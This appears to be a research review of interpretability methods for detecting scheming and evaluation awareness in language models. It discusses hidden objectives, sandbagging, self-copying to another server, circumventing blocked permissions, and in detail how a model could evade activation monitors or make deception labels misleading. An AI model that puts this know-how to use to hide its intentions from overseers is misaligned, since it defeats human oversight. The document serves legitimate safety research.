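Nobody can directly check whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken this belief and checked whether the explanations changed accordingly. For each transcript, they ran the verbalizer on 50 random tokens from Opus 4.6's responses and counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested if at least one explanation referred to a test. A language model graded the explanations, and its grades matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

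The researchers first compared tests with real use. The awareness rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never wrote anything about being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 26% for a popular coding benchmark, 16% for a test of destructive actions and under 1% for ordinary conversations with users. The researchers counted two of 50 internal coding sessions as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

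Next, they steered the model with a direction computed from prompts with and without a statement that it was being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the awareness rate and subtracting it lowered the rate. Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic. For instance, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a chatty message from someone who had just analysed a compound in the lab. The awareness rate fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

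This is good evidence that the verbalizer detects something that differs between tests and real use, but it is less clear that this something is a belief. As Šekrst and Geld point out, an activation that merely encoded how artificial a prompt looks would respond to the same changes in the same way. The grader also counted "Consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, although recognising a benchmark's format may not involve any thought about being tested. The steering result is the least surprising of the three, because steering adds a direction associated with testing to the activations that the verbalizer reads. The verbalizer could therefore mention testing regardless of what the model believed.

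The percentages also depend on how many tokens one reads, and the researchers agree that these figures are useful only for comparisons. Explanations that show no awareness of being tested are also weak evidence that the model is unaware. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, its own text revealed awareness more often than the explanations did. This was partly because the explanations covered only a sample of tokens, and the model mentioned the test in only a small part of a long response. But even explanations of tokens right next to such a mention showed no sign of awareness.

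### An audit of a model with a known flaw

A model organism can provide the ground truth that evaluation awareness lacks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study describes 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores when they contain chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An AI auditor had to discover that exploiting the biases was the common motive behind the model's odd habits.

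Anthropic reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, even without access to the training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. An SAE trained on the same ordinary text had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for exploiting reward models.

The result depended on choosing the right layer. The successful NLA used activations from just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. The team's other Claude NLAs used activations from two thirds of the way through the model, and explanations from NLAs trained at that depth mentioned specific habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor who didn't know which layer to use could easily have missed the motive.

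The verbalizer also started as a copy of the flawed model, so it inherited what that model had learned about the Oxford study. It could in principle have mentioned the study because of that training rather than anything in the activation. The failure at the later layer is some evidence against this, since a verbalizer relying only on what it had learned should have mentioned reward models there as well. A stronger control would be to run the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and check whether it still mentioned the study.

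### Whether the words come from the target model

This worry predates NLAs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested earlier verbalizers and found that the benchmarks used to evaluate them didn't require activations. On questions such as which currency a country uses, Llama 3.1 8B answered 64% correctly from the text alone, the same share as a trained verbalizer that read the activations.

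The researchers then trained target models on facts about invented people, which the verbalizer could get only from the targets' activations. When the names, foods and countries were all made up, the verbalizer got every question wrong. After the researchers trained it on the same facts, it answered an average of 24% of questions correctly. But it averaged 27% on a target model that had never been trained on those facts. Guessing accounts for some of the correct answers, since each question had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer was plainly not using what the target had learned.

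Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) replied in *Activation Oracles*. An *activation oracle* is a verbalizer that answers questions about activations instead of describing them freely. The researchers trained theirs on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a sentiment is positive or which words come just before or after the activation. They then applied the oracles, without retraining, to fine-tuned models that had learned new facts about invented people. The oracles answered correctly 14% of the time for open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for untrained open models. Since the oracles had never seen these facts, the extra correct answers must have come from the activations.

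Those scores are still low, and oracles rarely answer "I don't know". *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can also reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that text, which makes a good score hard to interpret. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their verbalizers into oracles, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. They prefer free-form descriptions for exploring a model's state because a question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer that the oracle could guess.

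*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that NLAs read the target. The researchers used 20 fine-tuned versions of each of four open models, with each version trained to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same neutral prompt, subtracted the original's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and passed the difference to the original model's NLA, which had never been trained on the secret word. The NLA's explanation named the right word for most versions.

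Comparing model versions ruled out most lucky guesses, because the verbalizer usually mentioned a word far more often for the version that was hiding it. The exceptions were "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song", which it mentioned for nearly every version. Without the comparison, those would also have counted as successes.

### When the target model changes

Suppose developers train an NLA for a model and then train the model further. The verbalizer sees only the activation and has no information about which version of the model produced it. What happens next depends on how the encoding has changed:

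| Change in the target model | What the old verbalizer would write | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| Activations move somewhere unfamiliar | Unreliable text | Falls |
| One concept moves to where another used to be | A fluent description of the wrong concept | Stays about the same |
| The information moves to a different layer | Nothing about the concept | Stays about the same |

Only the change in the top row gives a warning. In the middle row, for example, lying might now produce the activation that honest answers used to produce. The verbalizer would describe that activation as it did before, and the reconstructor would rebuild it just as accurately. The newly written explanation would then be wrong for the same reason as a stale feature label.

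Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured how the FVE changes when an original model's NLA is applied to the versions with secret words. The shift in the table below is the typical squared distance that fine-tuning moved an activation. A shift of 1 is about the normal spread between neutral prompts.

| Target model | Shift, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE, prompts about the secret | Change in FVE, neutral prompts |
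|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | −0.08 |

Light fine-tuning mostly did little harm to an old NLA, but in Llama, FVE fell about four times as much on prompts that triggered the new behavior as on neutral ones. Developers who checked an old NLA only on ordinary text could therefore miss the damage where the model had changed. Much heavier training, on over 5.5 trillion tokens of mostly code, made the Qwen NLA unusable. These are all measurements of FVE, so they can't show whether a description names the wrong concept.

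Anthropic usually trains its NLAs on early versions of a Claude model and applies them to later ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that NLAs seem to transfer well between versions, but say they didn't study this carefully.

A simple correction to the activations may sometimes be enough to keep using an old verbalizer. Dingeto continued to train small models until old probes did little better than chance, then ran the old and new versions on the same texts and fitted a linear map with a constant shift between their activations. This restored the probes in all nine cases and required no labels. The same map could in principle translate new activations for an old verbalizer. But this approach assumes that both versions' activations represent the same meaning for a given text, which may be false for whatever the training was meant to change. Common kinds of text would also largely determine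 the map, so it could be wrong about a rare behavior and still fit well overall.

Retraining the whole NLA takes more compute. For Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Retraining would solve the problem of unfamiliar activations. It should also correct many descriptions that name the wrong concept, because the new warm start pairs the new model's activations with summaries of known text. If the concept of piracy has moved, the verbalizer will learn its new location from texts about pirates.

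The same process can't do this for the model's own intentions. About 95% of the Claude NLAs' training text resembled ordinary web text, and the rest came from conversations with earlier Claude models. Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so they contain at best a guess about what any model intended. A retrained verbalizer has to describe intentions by generalising from text about other people's intentions and from whatever it inherited from the target model. What it inherited may help, as it perhaps did in the audit, but the training includes no check on the result. Retraining at the same layer also wouldn't recover information that has moved to another layer.

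Retraining the verbalizer also makes it harder to compare versions of a model. If the share of episodes with signs of test awareness rises from 5% to 8%, the model's test awareness may have increased, or the new verbalizer may just be more likely to mention tests. Developers could separate these two effects by running both verbalizers on both models' activations for the same transcripts. They could also repeat the three checks for evaluation awareness, which need no ground truth and so work equally well on a new verbalizer.

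## Whether a scheming model could make intention labels misleading

The lack of a check on intentions matters most if a model has something to hide. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considered a model that is somewhat better than human, pursues goals coherently and understands its own situation. Carlsmith put the chance that ordinary training would make such a model a schemer at about 25%, meaning that it would do well in training largely as part of a strategy to get power later, for itself or other AIs. This is a subjective estimate, and it doesn't tell us whether a schemer could keep a "deception" label inactive. The argument that it could needs four premises:

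1. The model's encoding of its intention can move while its behavior stays the same.
2. Something pushes the encoding to move.
3. The push hides the intention instead of removing it.
4. The developers don't notice.

Nobody appears to have documented a naturally arising case in which all four premises held. In the cases where a model kept a behavior but its activations no longer triggered a monitor that used to work, researchers had set up the pressure themselves. But the absence of natural cases is only weak evidence against the argument, because if the fourth premise holds, nobody would be in a position to report one.

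The first premise has the best support, since small models have kept giving harmful answers while probes on their activations failed to detect them. The main doubt is whether the premise also holds for an intention that a model acts on for weeks, because the encoding of such an intention can probably change much less.

The push could come from five sources, and most of them require no knowledge on the model's part.

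### A monitor's score in training

If a monitor's score is part of the training penalty, training adjusts the weights to lower that score, as it does for any other error. This doesn't require the model to have any information about the monitor.

Experiments have shown that this can happen, but not that it usually does. Wehner and Fritz's toxicity probe, for example, still worked nearly as well after they trained a model against it. Developers can also avoid this pressure by keeping monitors out of the reward.

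A model that did know about the penalty might be able to protect its intention. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) points out that training computes its updates from the activations, so a model that can shape its activations might also shape the updates. If it kept its "deception" feature quiet throughout training, there would be nothing to penalize. The paper does not test this conjecture.

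### Discarding flagged versions

Developers might train several versions of a model and discard those that a monitor flags. Here too the model needs no knowledge. Let $\pi$ be the share of versions that scheme, $s$ the share of schemers that the monitor flags, and $f$ the share of honest versions that it flags by mistake. Among the versions that pass, the share of schemers is

$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

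Suppose the monitor flags 80% of schemers and 5% of honest versions. If 10% of versions scheme, only 2.3% of the versions that pass are schemers, so discarding flagged versions helps a great deal. But if the training recipe produces a schemer 90% of the time, 65% of the versions that pass are schemers. Developers who kept retraining until a version passed would need fewer than four attempts on average. About two times in three, they would end up with a schemer on which the label is inactive, and running the same monitor again would not detect it.

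Discarding flagged versions of a model exerts much less pressure than a training penalty, because it only chooses among existing versions, while a penalty adjusts the weights at every step. Discarding could favor a version whose scheming the monitor already misses, but it probably couldn't produce an elaborate disguise. There seem to be no experiments on this with feature labels. The closest evidence is that Cundy and Gleave's models settled on kinds of lies that the probe had missed from the start. A flagged version is therefore a reason to change the training recipe, and developers who simply retrain the same way should keep a second monitor that isn't used to decide which versions to discard.

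### Drift with no aim behind it

Drift also doesn't require the model to know about the labels. There is plenty of evidence that it happens during fine-tuning, and it can happen without any training. In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback*, models repeated one unchanged sentence throughout a conversation, and the sentence's scores on six monitors moved by tens of points on a 100-point scale, whether the models saw real or random scores. A threshold that works on short texts may therefore fail late in a long conversation.

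But drift alone is unlikely to hide a concept from its old label. If the concept's direction turns by an angle $\theta$ and its strength stays the same, the label's score falls to a fraction $\cos\theta$ of its original value, which is 87% after a turn of 30 degrees and 50% after 60. Bringing the score close to zero takes a turn of nearly 90 degrees, and drift has no tendency to stop there.

General drift should damage other labels besides "deception", so developers can monitor some that are easy to check, such as "pirates". If those still work, general drift probably hasn't broken the "deception" label. This check won't detect pressure on one label alone. It can also miss ordinary training that mainly changes features in one area, as chat training did with refusal-related features in Gemma 2 2B.

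### The model's control over its own activations

This is the only source where the scheming model does the hiding itself. It would have to know that a monitor reads its activations, have some idea of what the monitor looks for, and weaken that signal without losing the plan. Models probably know in a general way that they are monitored. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that models know things like "Someone's probably monitoring my chain of thought." But a model could know this without knowing which direction in its activations to avoid.

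*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) adapts neurofeedback, a neuroscience method in which people see a live score computed from their brain activity and learn to change it. The researchers picked a direction in a model's activations, such as one that separates moral from immoral sentences. They showed the model up to 256 sentences, each labelled 0 or 1 according to its activation along that direction, and told it to imitate one of the labels. In the explicit task, the model wrote its own sentence. In the implicit task, the researchers supplied a random sentence, so the model could follow the instruction only by changing its activations.

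Llama and Qwen models had some success at both tasks, but the effect was much smaller in the implicit one. Control was generally better in larger models and deeper layers, and for directions with a clear meaning. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations beyond their usual range. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can control only a small part of their activation space, and recommended that monitors use directions outside that part.

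A simpler explanation for much of this is that a model that sees kind sentences labelled 1 can write another kind sentence without access to its activations. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) points out that even in the implicit task, the model may be preparing to write a kind sentence when the researchers substitute a different one.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested a related task in which the model only had to predict the labels. For labels based on the main directions of variation in the activations, a simple classifier that saw only the numbers representing each word before the first layer did at least as well as the model. The researchers also trained a direction on randomly shuffled moral labels, so that it had no meaning a reader could guess. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more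 common label.

Aoki and colleagues removed the shortcut. Their models repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and saw only a score after each turn. The score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth, and rewarded either one answer or its opposite. Half of the 120 tests used the probe, and half used the model's own judgment of the sentence. In 45 of the 120, the two kinds of reward produced a significant difference in the right direction. All the effects were small. For the probe, the difference between the averages was less than half the usual spread of the scores, so someone given one score from each condition could tell which was which at most about 64% of the time. On true and false statements, the closest of the three to lying, only 8 of 40 tests were significant.

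*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback* measured how much models gain from choosing their words. When Gemma 4 31B wrote freely, it moved its own scores by 24 points and other models' scores by similar amounts, so it had apparently learned which sentences score well. With the sentence fixed, the largest effect in any model was 1.8 points.

The researchers then used sentences flagged by the six monitors, one of which was for deception. On average across the monitors, no model learned to lower the score. Telling the models what the monitor detected and suggesting a strategy didn't help, nor did letting them reason first. Without reasoning, only Qwen3.5-27B moved the scores in the instructed direction, and it could only raise them, by about one point.

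A scheming model in real use could choose its own words, so Ji-An and colleagues expect its evasion to look more like the explicit task. But the model would rarely see the monitor's score, and without the score it couldn't learn which words evade the monitor.

Direct instructions have larger effects than scores. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told Claude models to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, and promising a reward for thinking about it had about the same effect. Models told not to think about the word still represented it weakly.

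Kowalski and colleagues ran a similar test on 25 open models and used probes on nine of them, with the threshold set for 1% false positives. When the models were told to think about a concept such as "bread", the probes detected it in nearly every trial for most of the nine. When the models were told *not* to think about it, the probes detected it in only 5–21% of trials. An NLA for Gemma 3 27B mentioned the concept in 32% of trials when the model was told to think about it, and in none of 500 trials when it was told not to.

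Kowalski and colleagues describe this as evading monitors, but it isn't clear that the models had anything to hide. Copying a sentence about a bus doesn't require a model to use the concept of bread. Most models only lowered the signal to about where it would have been if nobody had mentioned bread, so a monitor that reported no bread may have been right. A scheming model would have to lower the signal while still using its plan. To test whether a model can do this, researchers could ask it to steer a conversation towards bread while keeping the probe's score low.

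It is also unclear whether this ability is growing. On the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, models scored between 0.06 and 0.54. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored highest, and within most families newer models seemed to score lower. Yet the scores of two Olmo models rose during training from between 0.09 and 0.23 to about 0.4, although no training stage targeted this ability. Most models could also increase a concept's strength in steps when told to think about it "at intensity 2 out of 4", which might help a scheming model stay just below a threshold, but none could confine a concept to a particular layer.

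To hide something well, a model would probably also need to be able to tell what its activations contain. Lindsey tested this ability by adding the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection.

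Singh and colleagues added trials to a similar experiment. In these trials, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but nothing was injected. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported an injection in these trials too, so they may have noticed only that something was odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, likewise found that models can detect an anomaly but name the wrong concept. A scheming model that knew only that its activations were unusual wouldn't know what to hide.

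Ordinary prompts may understate a model's ability to detect injected signals. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that removing directions related to refusal improved detection by about 50%. All these experiments use injected signals, which are artificial and often strong, and a model may be worse at noticing its own ordinary ones.

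### A labelling model that describes features wrongly

A label may be wrong even if the encoding has not moved. This requires no knowledge on the scheming model's part, because the error comes from the model that writes the labels. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, explains how training could produce such errors even in a capable labelling model.

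Their example is an AI that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, works out what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The image would look fine, but the predictor has to account for the tampering to predict it correctly. The developers therefore train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" using the predictor's internal state. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

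Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* expresses what the predictor has computed in human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases, people believe the truth, so both give the same answers. They differ only where people most need the reporter, when the tampering is too sophisticated for them to detect.

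Mistakes in the training data favour the human simulator. If people judge 10 of 1,000 cases wrongly, the direct translator's answers differ from theirs in those 10 cases, while the simulator copies every mistake and gets a perfect score.

The usual way of labelling SAE features is close to human simulation by design, because the labelling model has only the information that a reader of the excerpts would have. Suppose a feature is active when a model fails a chemistry question on purpose. The excerpts contain wrong answers to chemistry questions, so the label will probably be something like "errors in chemistry". That label may score well, because the scoring model is given the same kind of text.

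A verbalizer receives the activation, so it could in principle be a direct translator. But NLAs start from summaries that Claude wrote from the text alone, which pulls them towards what a reader would believe. Their descriptions may still reflect what a reader would believe even if they depend on the activation. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers change with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could earn this reward by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories plausible to a person.

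Christiano and colleagues were looking for methods that work in the worst case. They don't claim that training would favour the human simulator, and they find it plausible that direct translation is the more natural solution. The false details in NLA explanations don't show which kind of reporter an NLA is.

A labelling model could also mislabel features on purpose. It would have to recognise from a few short excerpts that a feature concerned scheming, be inclined to protect the other model, and find a harmless-sounding label that still scored well. There seems to be no evidence that this has happened. Developers can make it harder by having a model from another company write or score some of the labels.

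### Whether the intention goes away

Training pressure might make a model honest instead of secretive, so the third premise needs its own support. Suppose a bad behavior earns a model $b$ in training, the monitor's penalty for it is $p$, and hiding it from the monitor costs $c$ in lost performance. Misbehaving openly earns $b-p$, misbehaving in secret earns $b-c$, and behaving well earns 0. Hiding earns the most when

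$$c < b \quad\text{and}\quad c < p$$

If $b$ is 3, $p$ is 5 and $c$ is 1, hiding earns 2 and is the best option. If $c$ rises to 4, hiding earns −1 and the model does better by behaving well. But training makes small changes and keeps those that help, rather than comparing all three options, so it may reach honesty first even where hiding would earn more.

The effect of penalizing lies also depends on what the model wants. Carlsmith distinguishes schemers from models that only want reward in the current episode, which can also pretend to be aligned. If a penalty means that lying no longer increases reward, a model that only wants reward has no reason left to lie. A schemer has a goal beyond training, so it may stop lying for now and keep that goal. The feature labeled "deception" would then stop activating because the model really was behaving honestly, and the way the model represents deception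 wouldn't need to have changed. Results from training can't show whether the feature would activate when the model later acted on its goal.

### Whether developers would notice

*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) gives reasons to think that developers might not notice misleading intention labels. Interpretability methods make errors, there is no ground truth to check them against, and it is hard to prove that deception is absent. For example, the intention could be in the part of the activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct.

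A sufficiently intelligent system could also get around behavioural tests, so Nanda doesn't conclude that developers should rely on those instead. Nanda doubts that current research will produce *any* highly reliable way to monitor superintelligent systems, but still sees interpretability as worth having alongside other defences, such as training models to be more forthcoming and setting up honeypots, situations that tempt a model to reveal its intentions. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda described giving up on complete explanations of models in favour of methods that researchers can test on concrete tasks.

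Combining the layers makes the fourth premise harder to satisfy. Suppose a model misbehaves 300 times, and each time there is a 1% chance that a log or a honeypot exposes it. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one exposure is 95%. Developers can then check whether the "deception" feature was active at the time, and if it wasn't, they know the label misses such cases. This doesn't help with a scheming model that never misbehaves before a single decisive act.

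Developers also have to act on what they find. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* doubts that evidence from inside a model would convince other people that the model is deceptive. That seems right if the only evidence is a feature label, since the feature might mean something else and a company would be reluctant to withdraw a profitable model because of it. Labels may be more useful for deciding where to look for bad behavior.

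### A plan the model considers legitimate

A "deception" feature may also stay inactive without the model trying to suppress it or knowing that anyone is monitoring it. Suppose a model becomes convinced that its developers would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and it copies itself to another server without telling them. It might represent this as making a backup, in which case a feature that responds to people knowingly doing wrong would probably not activate.

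There is little evidence on this question. When Claude Mythos Preview planned a way around the blocked permissions setting, features for secrecy and evasion activated even though the model seemed to regard the workaround as legitimate. Labels that describe acts, such as getting around a check, may therefore remain more reliable than labels that imply guilt.

A plan that depends on the developers not finding out also requires the model to keep track of what they know. A feature that represents somebody lacking information could reveal this tracking even if the model did not represent its plan as wrong. But the same feature would presumably be active when a model helps to organise a surprise party or keeps a patient's records confidential.

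### Why a plan may be hard to hide

The best argument for intention labels is that a schemer has to represent its plan to act on it. In the diamond example, the predictor can't foresee the false image without representing the tampering somewhere. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) proposes that a concept often stays active inside the model even when it is kept out of the text. A model that has to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives may still represent them, and could mention cutting boards as a result.

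A scheming model could, however, represent its plan in a different direction from the labeled one. It also may not need to represent the plan at every step. Suppose the model once failed biology questions deliberately, to seem harmless, and further training turned this into a habit. It would then fail them without representing any reason for doing so. An inactive "deception" feature would be accurate, but the developers would still underestimate the model's abilities.

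A scheming model also can't foresee every monitor that developers will use later, because they can keep old transcripts and model weights and apply methods that didn't exist when the model was trained. If five monitors each catch 60% of plans and their misses are independent, only about 1% of plans will escape all five. But monitors often rely on the same assumptions, such as that a concept has a single direction, and a model could benefit from the resulting blind spot without foreseeing any particular monitor. If 30% of plans are encoded in a way that none of the five can read, adding more monitors of the same kind will never bring the miss rate below 30%.

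Finally, hiding may reduce a model's performance, as it did when models had to write SQL without activating monitors. Kowalski and colleagues found some evidence about how much spare capacity a model has by telling Gemma 3 27B to think about an unrelated concept while it factored polynomials. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 11% as the problems got harder. Thinking about the concept didn't lower accuracy at any difficulty, but the concept's signal weakened on harder problems and was no longer clearly above zero on the hardest. Holding an idle concept is easier than disguising one in use, so this result is little evidence of how much performance a scheming model would lose.

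In the copying task, the extra concept was strongest on punctuation and small words such as "the", where the model has little else to represent. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that monitors could instead read tokens where a model has less room to adjust its activations. They haven't tested whether this would reveal a plan a model is trying to hide.

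## What a label is worth as evidence

Nobody has yet tested an intention label on a model known to be scheming, so the evidence comes from six cases that each partly resemble this situation.

| Case | What researchers read | Training pressure | Truth known | What failed | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Secret Agenda* | SAE features with deception labels | None known | Yes, within a game | Label | Not tried |
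| Bailey and colleagues | Probes and SAE features | Deliberate evasion | Yes | Encoding | Not settled |
| Cundy and Gleave | A probe on the original model | Indirect, through preference data | Yes | Text (the model told other lies) | Tried in the follow-up, no gain |
| Wehner and Fritz | Toxicity probes | Direct penalty, or choice of training pairs | Nearly, from a text classifier | Encoding, slightly | Tried, recovered a small loss |
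| Claude Mythos Preview | SAE features and a verbalizer | No direct pressure | Actions yes, motives no | Causal role | Not reported |
| Natural language autoencoders | Written explanations | None | Only for a planted objective | Label (false details) | Not tested |

Labels failed even without training pressure, so keeping monitors out of training isn't enough to make them reliable. The clearest encoding failures occurred when researchers deliberately tried to cause them. But when Wehner and Fritz applied training pressure directly to a probe, it did surprisingly little damage to the probe.

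Refitting can only repair a failure of encoding. It can't help if a feature never responded to lies, and it helps little if the model now tells the kinds of lies that the monitor always missed. It also can't correct a change in a feature's causal role, because a refitted feature can track a concept perfectly and still have an unexpected effect on behavior.

Researchers knew the truth only for concepts that a reader could check, such as toxicity or a false claim about a role in a game. The labels in Mythos Preview were the closest to the ones people want for scheming, but researchers did not know that model's motives.

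No case combines a labeled feature that worked before training, training that pushed against that feature, and known lies from the model afterwards. Any estimate of how strong the evidence from a label is after training therefore has to start from assumed numbers.

### From a reading to a probability

Suppose 10% of models scheme, and a feature labeled "scheming" activates in 90% of schemers' transcripts and 5% of other models' transcripts. Then suppose training obfuscates the schemers' activations, so the feature activates in only 30% of their transcripts. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models with one transcript each.

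| Reading | Schemers (100) | Others (900) | Chance that the model schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, no obfuscation | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| Inactive, no obfuscation | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| Active, with obfuscation | 30 | 45 | 40% |
| Inactive, with obfuscation | 70 | 855 | 7.6% |

Without obfuscation, an inactive label is very reassuring because it lowers the chance of scheming from 10% to about 1.2%. With obfuscation, an inactive label provides very little reassurance, lowering the chance only to 7.6%, but an active label still raises it from 10% to 40%.

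The difference comes from how each reading depends on the true positive rate $s$ and the false positive rate $f$. An inactive label multiplies the odds of scheming by $(1-s)/(1-f)$, and an active label multiplies them by $s/f$.

Obfuscation cuts $s$ from 90% to 30%, so an active label multiplies the odds of scheming by 6 instead of 18. The share of schemers that the label misses rises from 10% to 70%, so an inactive label divides the odds by only 1.4 instead of 9.5. If obfuscation lowered $s$ further, to 5%, the same as $f$, neither reading would change the odds.

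Even a modest chance of obfuscation makes an inactive label weaker evidence against scheming. If there is a one in ten chance that a schemer's activations are obfuscated, the average miss rate rises from 10% to 16%. The chance of scheming given an inactive label is then 1.8%, about 50% higher than the 1.2% we would get by ignoring obfuscation.

More transcripts from the same model may not help, because if the label misses the model's way of encoding its plan once, it will probably miss it every time. If ten transcripts were independent, ten inactive readings would lower the chance of scheming to about 0.5%, even with obfuscation. In the worst case, the ten readings provide no more evidence than one, and the chance stays at 7.6%.

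An active label loses its value through false positives. These become more common if drift makes the feature respond to ordinary secrecy, or if the model is used for fraud detection and often processes text about deceit. If $f$ rises from 5% to 30%, an active label raises the chance of scheming from 10% to only 25%, even without obfuscation. With obfuscation, the label is equally common in schemers and others, so the chance stays at 10%.

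Searching through many labels has a similar effect. If an auditor flags a model whenever any of 20 independent labels is active, each with a false positive rate of 5%, a flag raises the probability that the model is scheming to only about 15%, even if every schemer is flagged.

The 10% starting value is also an assumption. If we start from Carlsmith's subjective 25% instead, the chance after seeing an inactive label is 3.4% without obfuscation and about 20% with it.

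### Why the real rates are unknown

To measure the rates instead of assuming them, researchers would need transcripts they can confidently call deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that such transcripts don't yet exist for strategic deception, and that each of the obvious ways to get them has problems.

Researchers can collect examples of deception from models that write out a plan to deceive in their reasoning. These transcripts are easy to classify, but any deception that the model doesn't write about ends up among the honest examples. Suppose a feature labeled "deception" activates in 90% of written-out deceptions and 10% of silent ones. Researchers would measure a true positive rate of 90%, and could be badly wrong about a later model that deceives silently.

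Role-play can cause the opposite error, making a good label look mediocre. When Smith and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK and asked what job their author most likely had, it very often guessed AI safety researcher, but it rarely did so for prompts from real applications. If 40 of 100 supposed deceptions are really fiction, a feature that activates in 90% of real deception and 5% of fiction would activate in only 56 of the 100.

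Researchers can also train a model to hold a certain belief and lie about it. But fine-tuning mainly shapes what a model does, so they would still have to find out what it believes. The simplest way is to ask it, but a realistic test needs a model that doesn't confess as soon as someone asks, and training it to conceal the belief removes that check.

Mistakes that arise during ordinary work can be just as hard to classify, though they seem more natural. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for a second model that decides on them. The reward favoured applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The summarising model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have planned to conceal its reasons, or it may just have learned to use harsher words for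 some applicants. A feature labelled "scheming" should activate only if there was a plan, and we can't tell from the summaries whether there was one.

Smith and colleagues allow that a monitor built on simple lies might also work on scheming. But they argue that nobody could currently show that it does, and that developers would want such evidence before pausing a deployment because of a monitor.

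They also suggest a test that avoids classifying individual transcripts. Two equally skilled players of a game that rewards lying should each win half the time. If one of them gets a lie detector and starts to win more often, the detector is useful. This seems a good idea, although in a game like Werewolf the detector could also raise the win rate by recognising who has the villain's role. A higher win rate also wouldn't provide the values of $s$ and $f$ needed for the calculation.

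### An audit where the truth was known

The alternative is to plant the flaw, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model, the Claude model that auditors with an NLA later investigated, secretly exploits the biases of reward models. Four human teams who didn't know this objective tried to discover it, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

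That result is encouraging for auditing, but it doesn't isolate what SAEs contributed, because auditors can also question the model and use other tools. People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents playing it many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to winning. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent, so it may succeed less often on other models.

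In one example, an agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by testing the model. The agent used the internal signal to choose what to test, and the evidence came from the model's answers.

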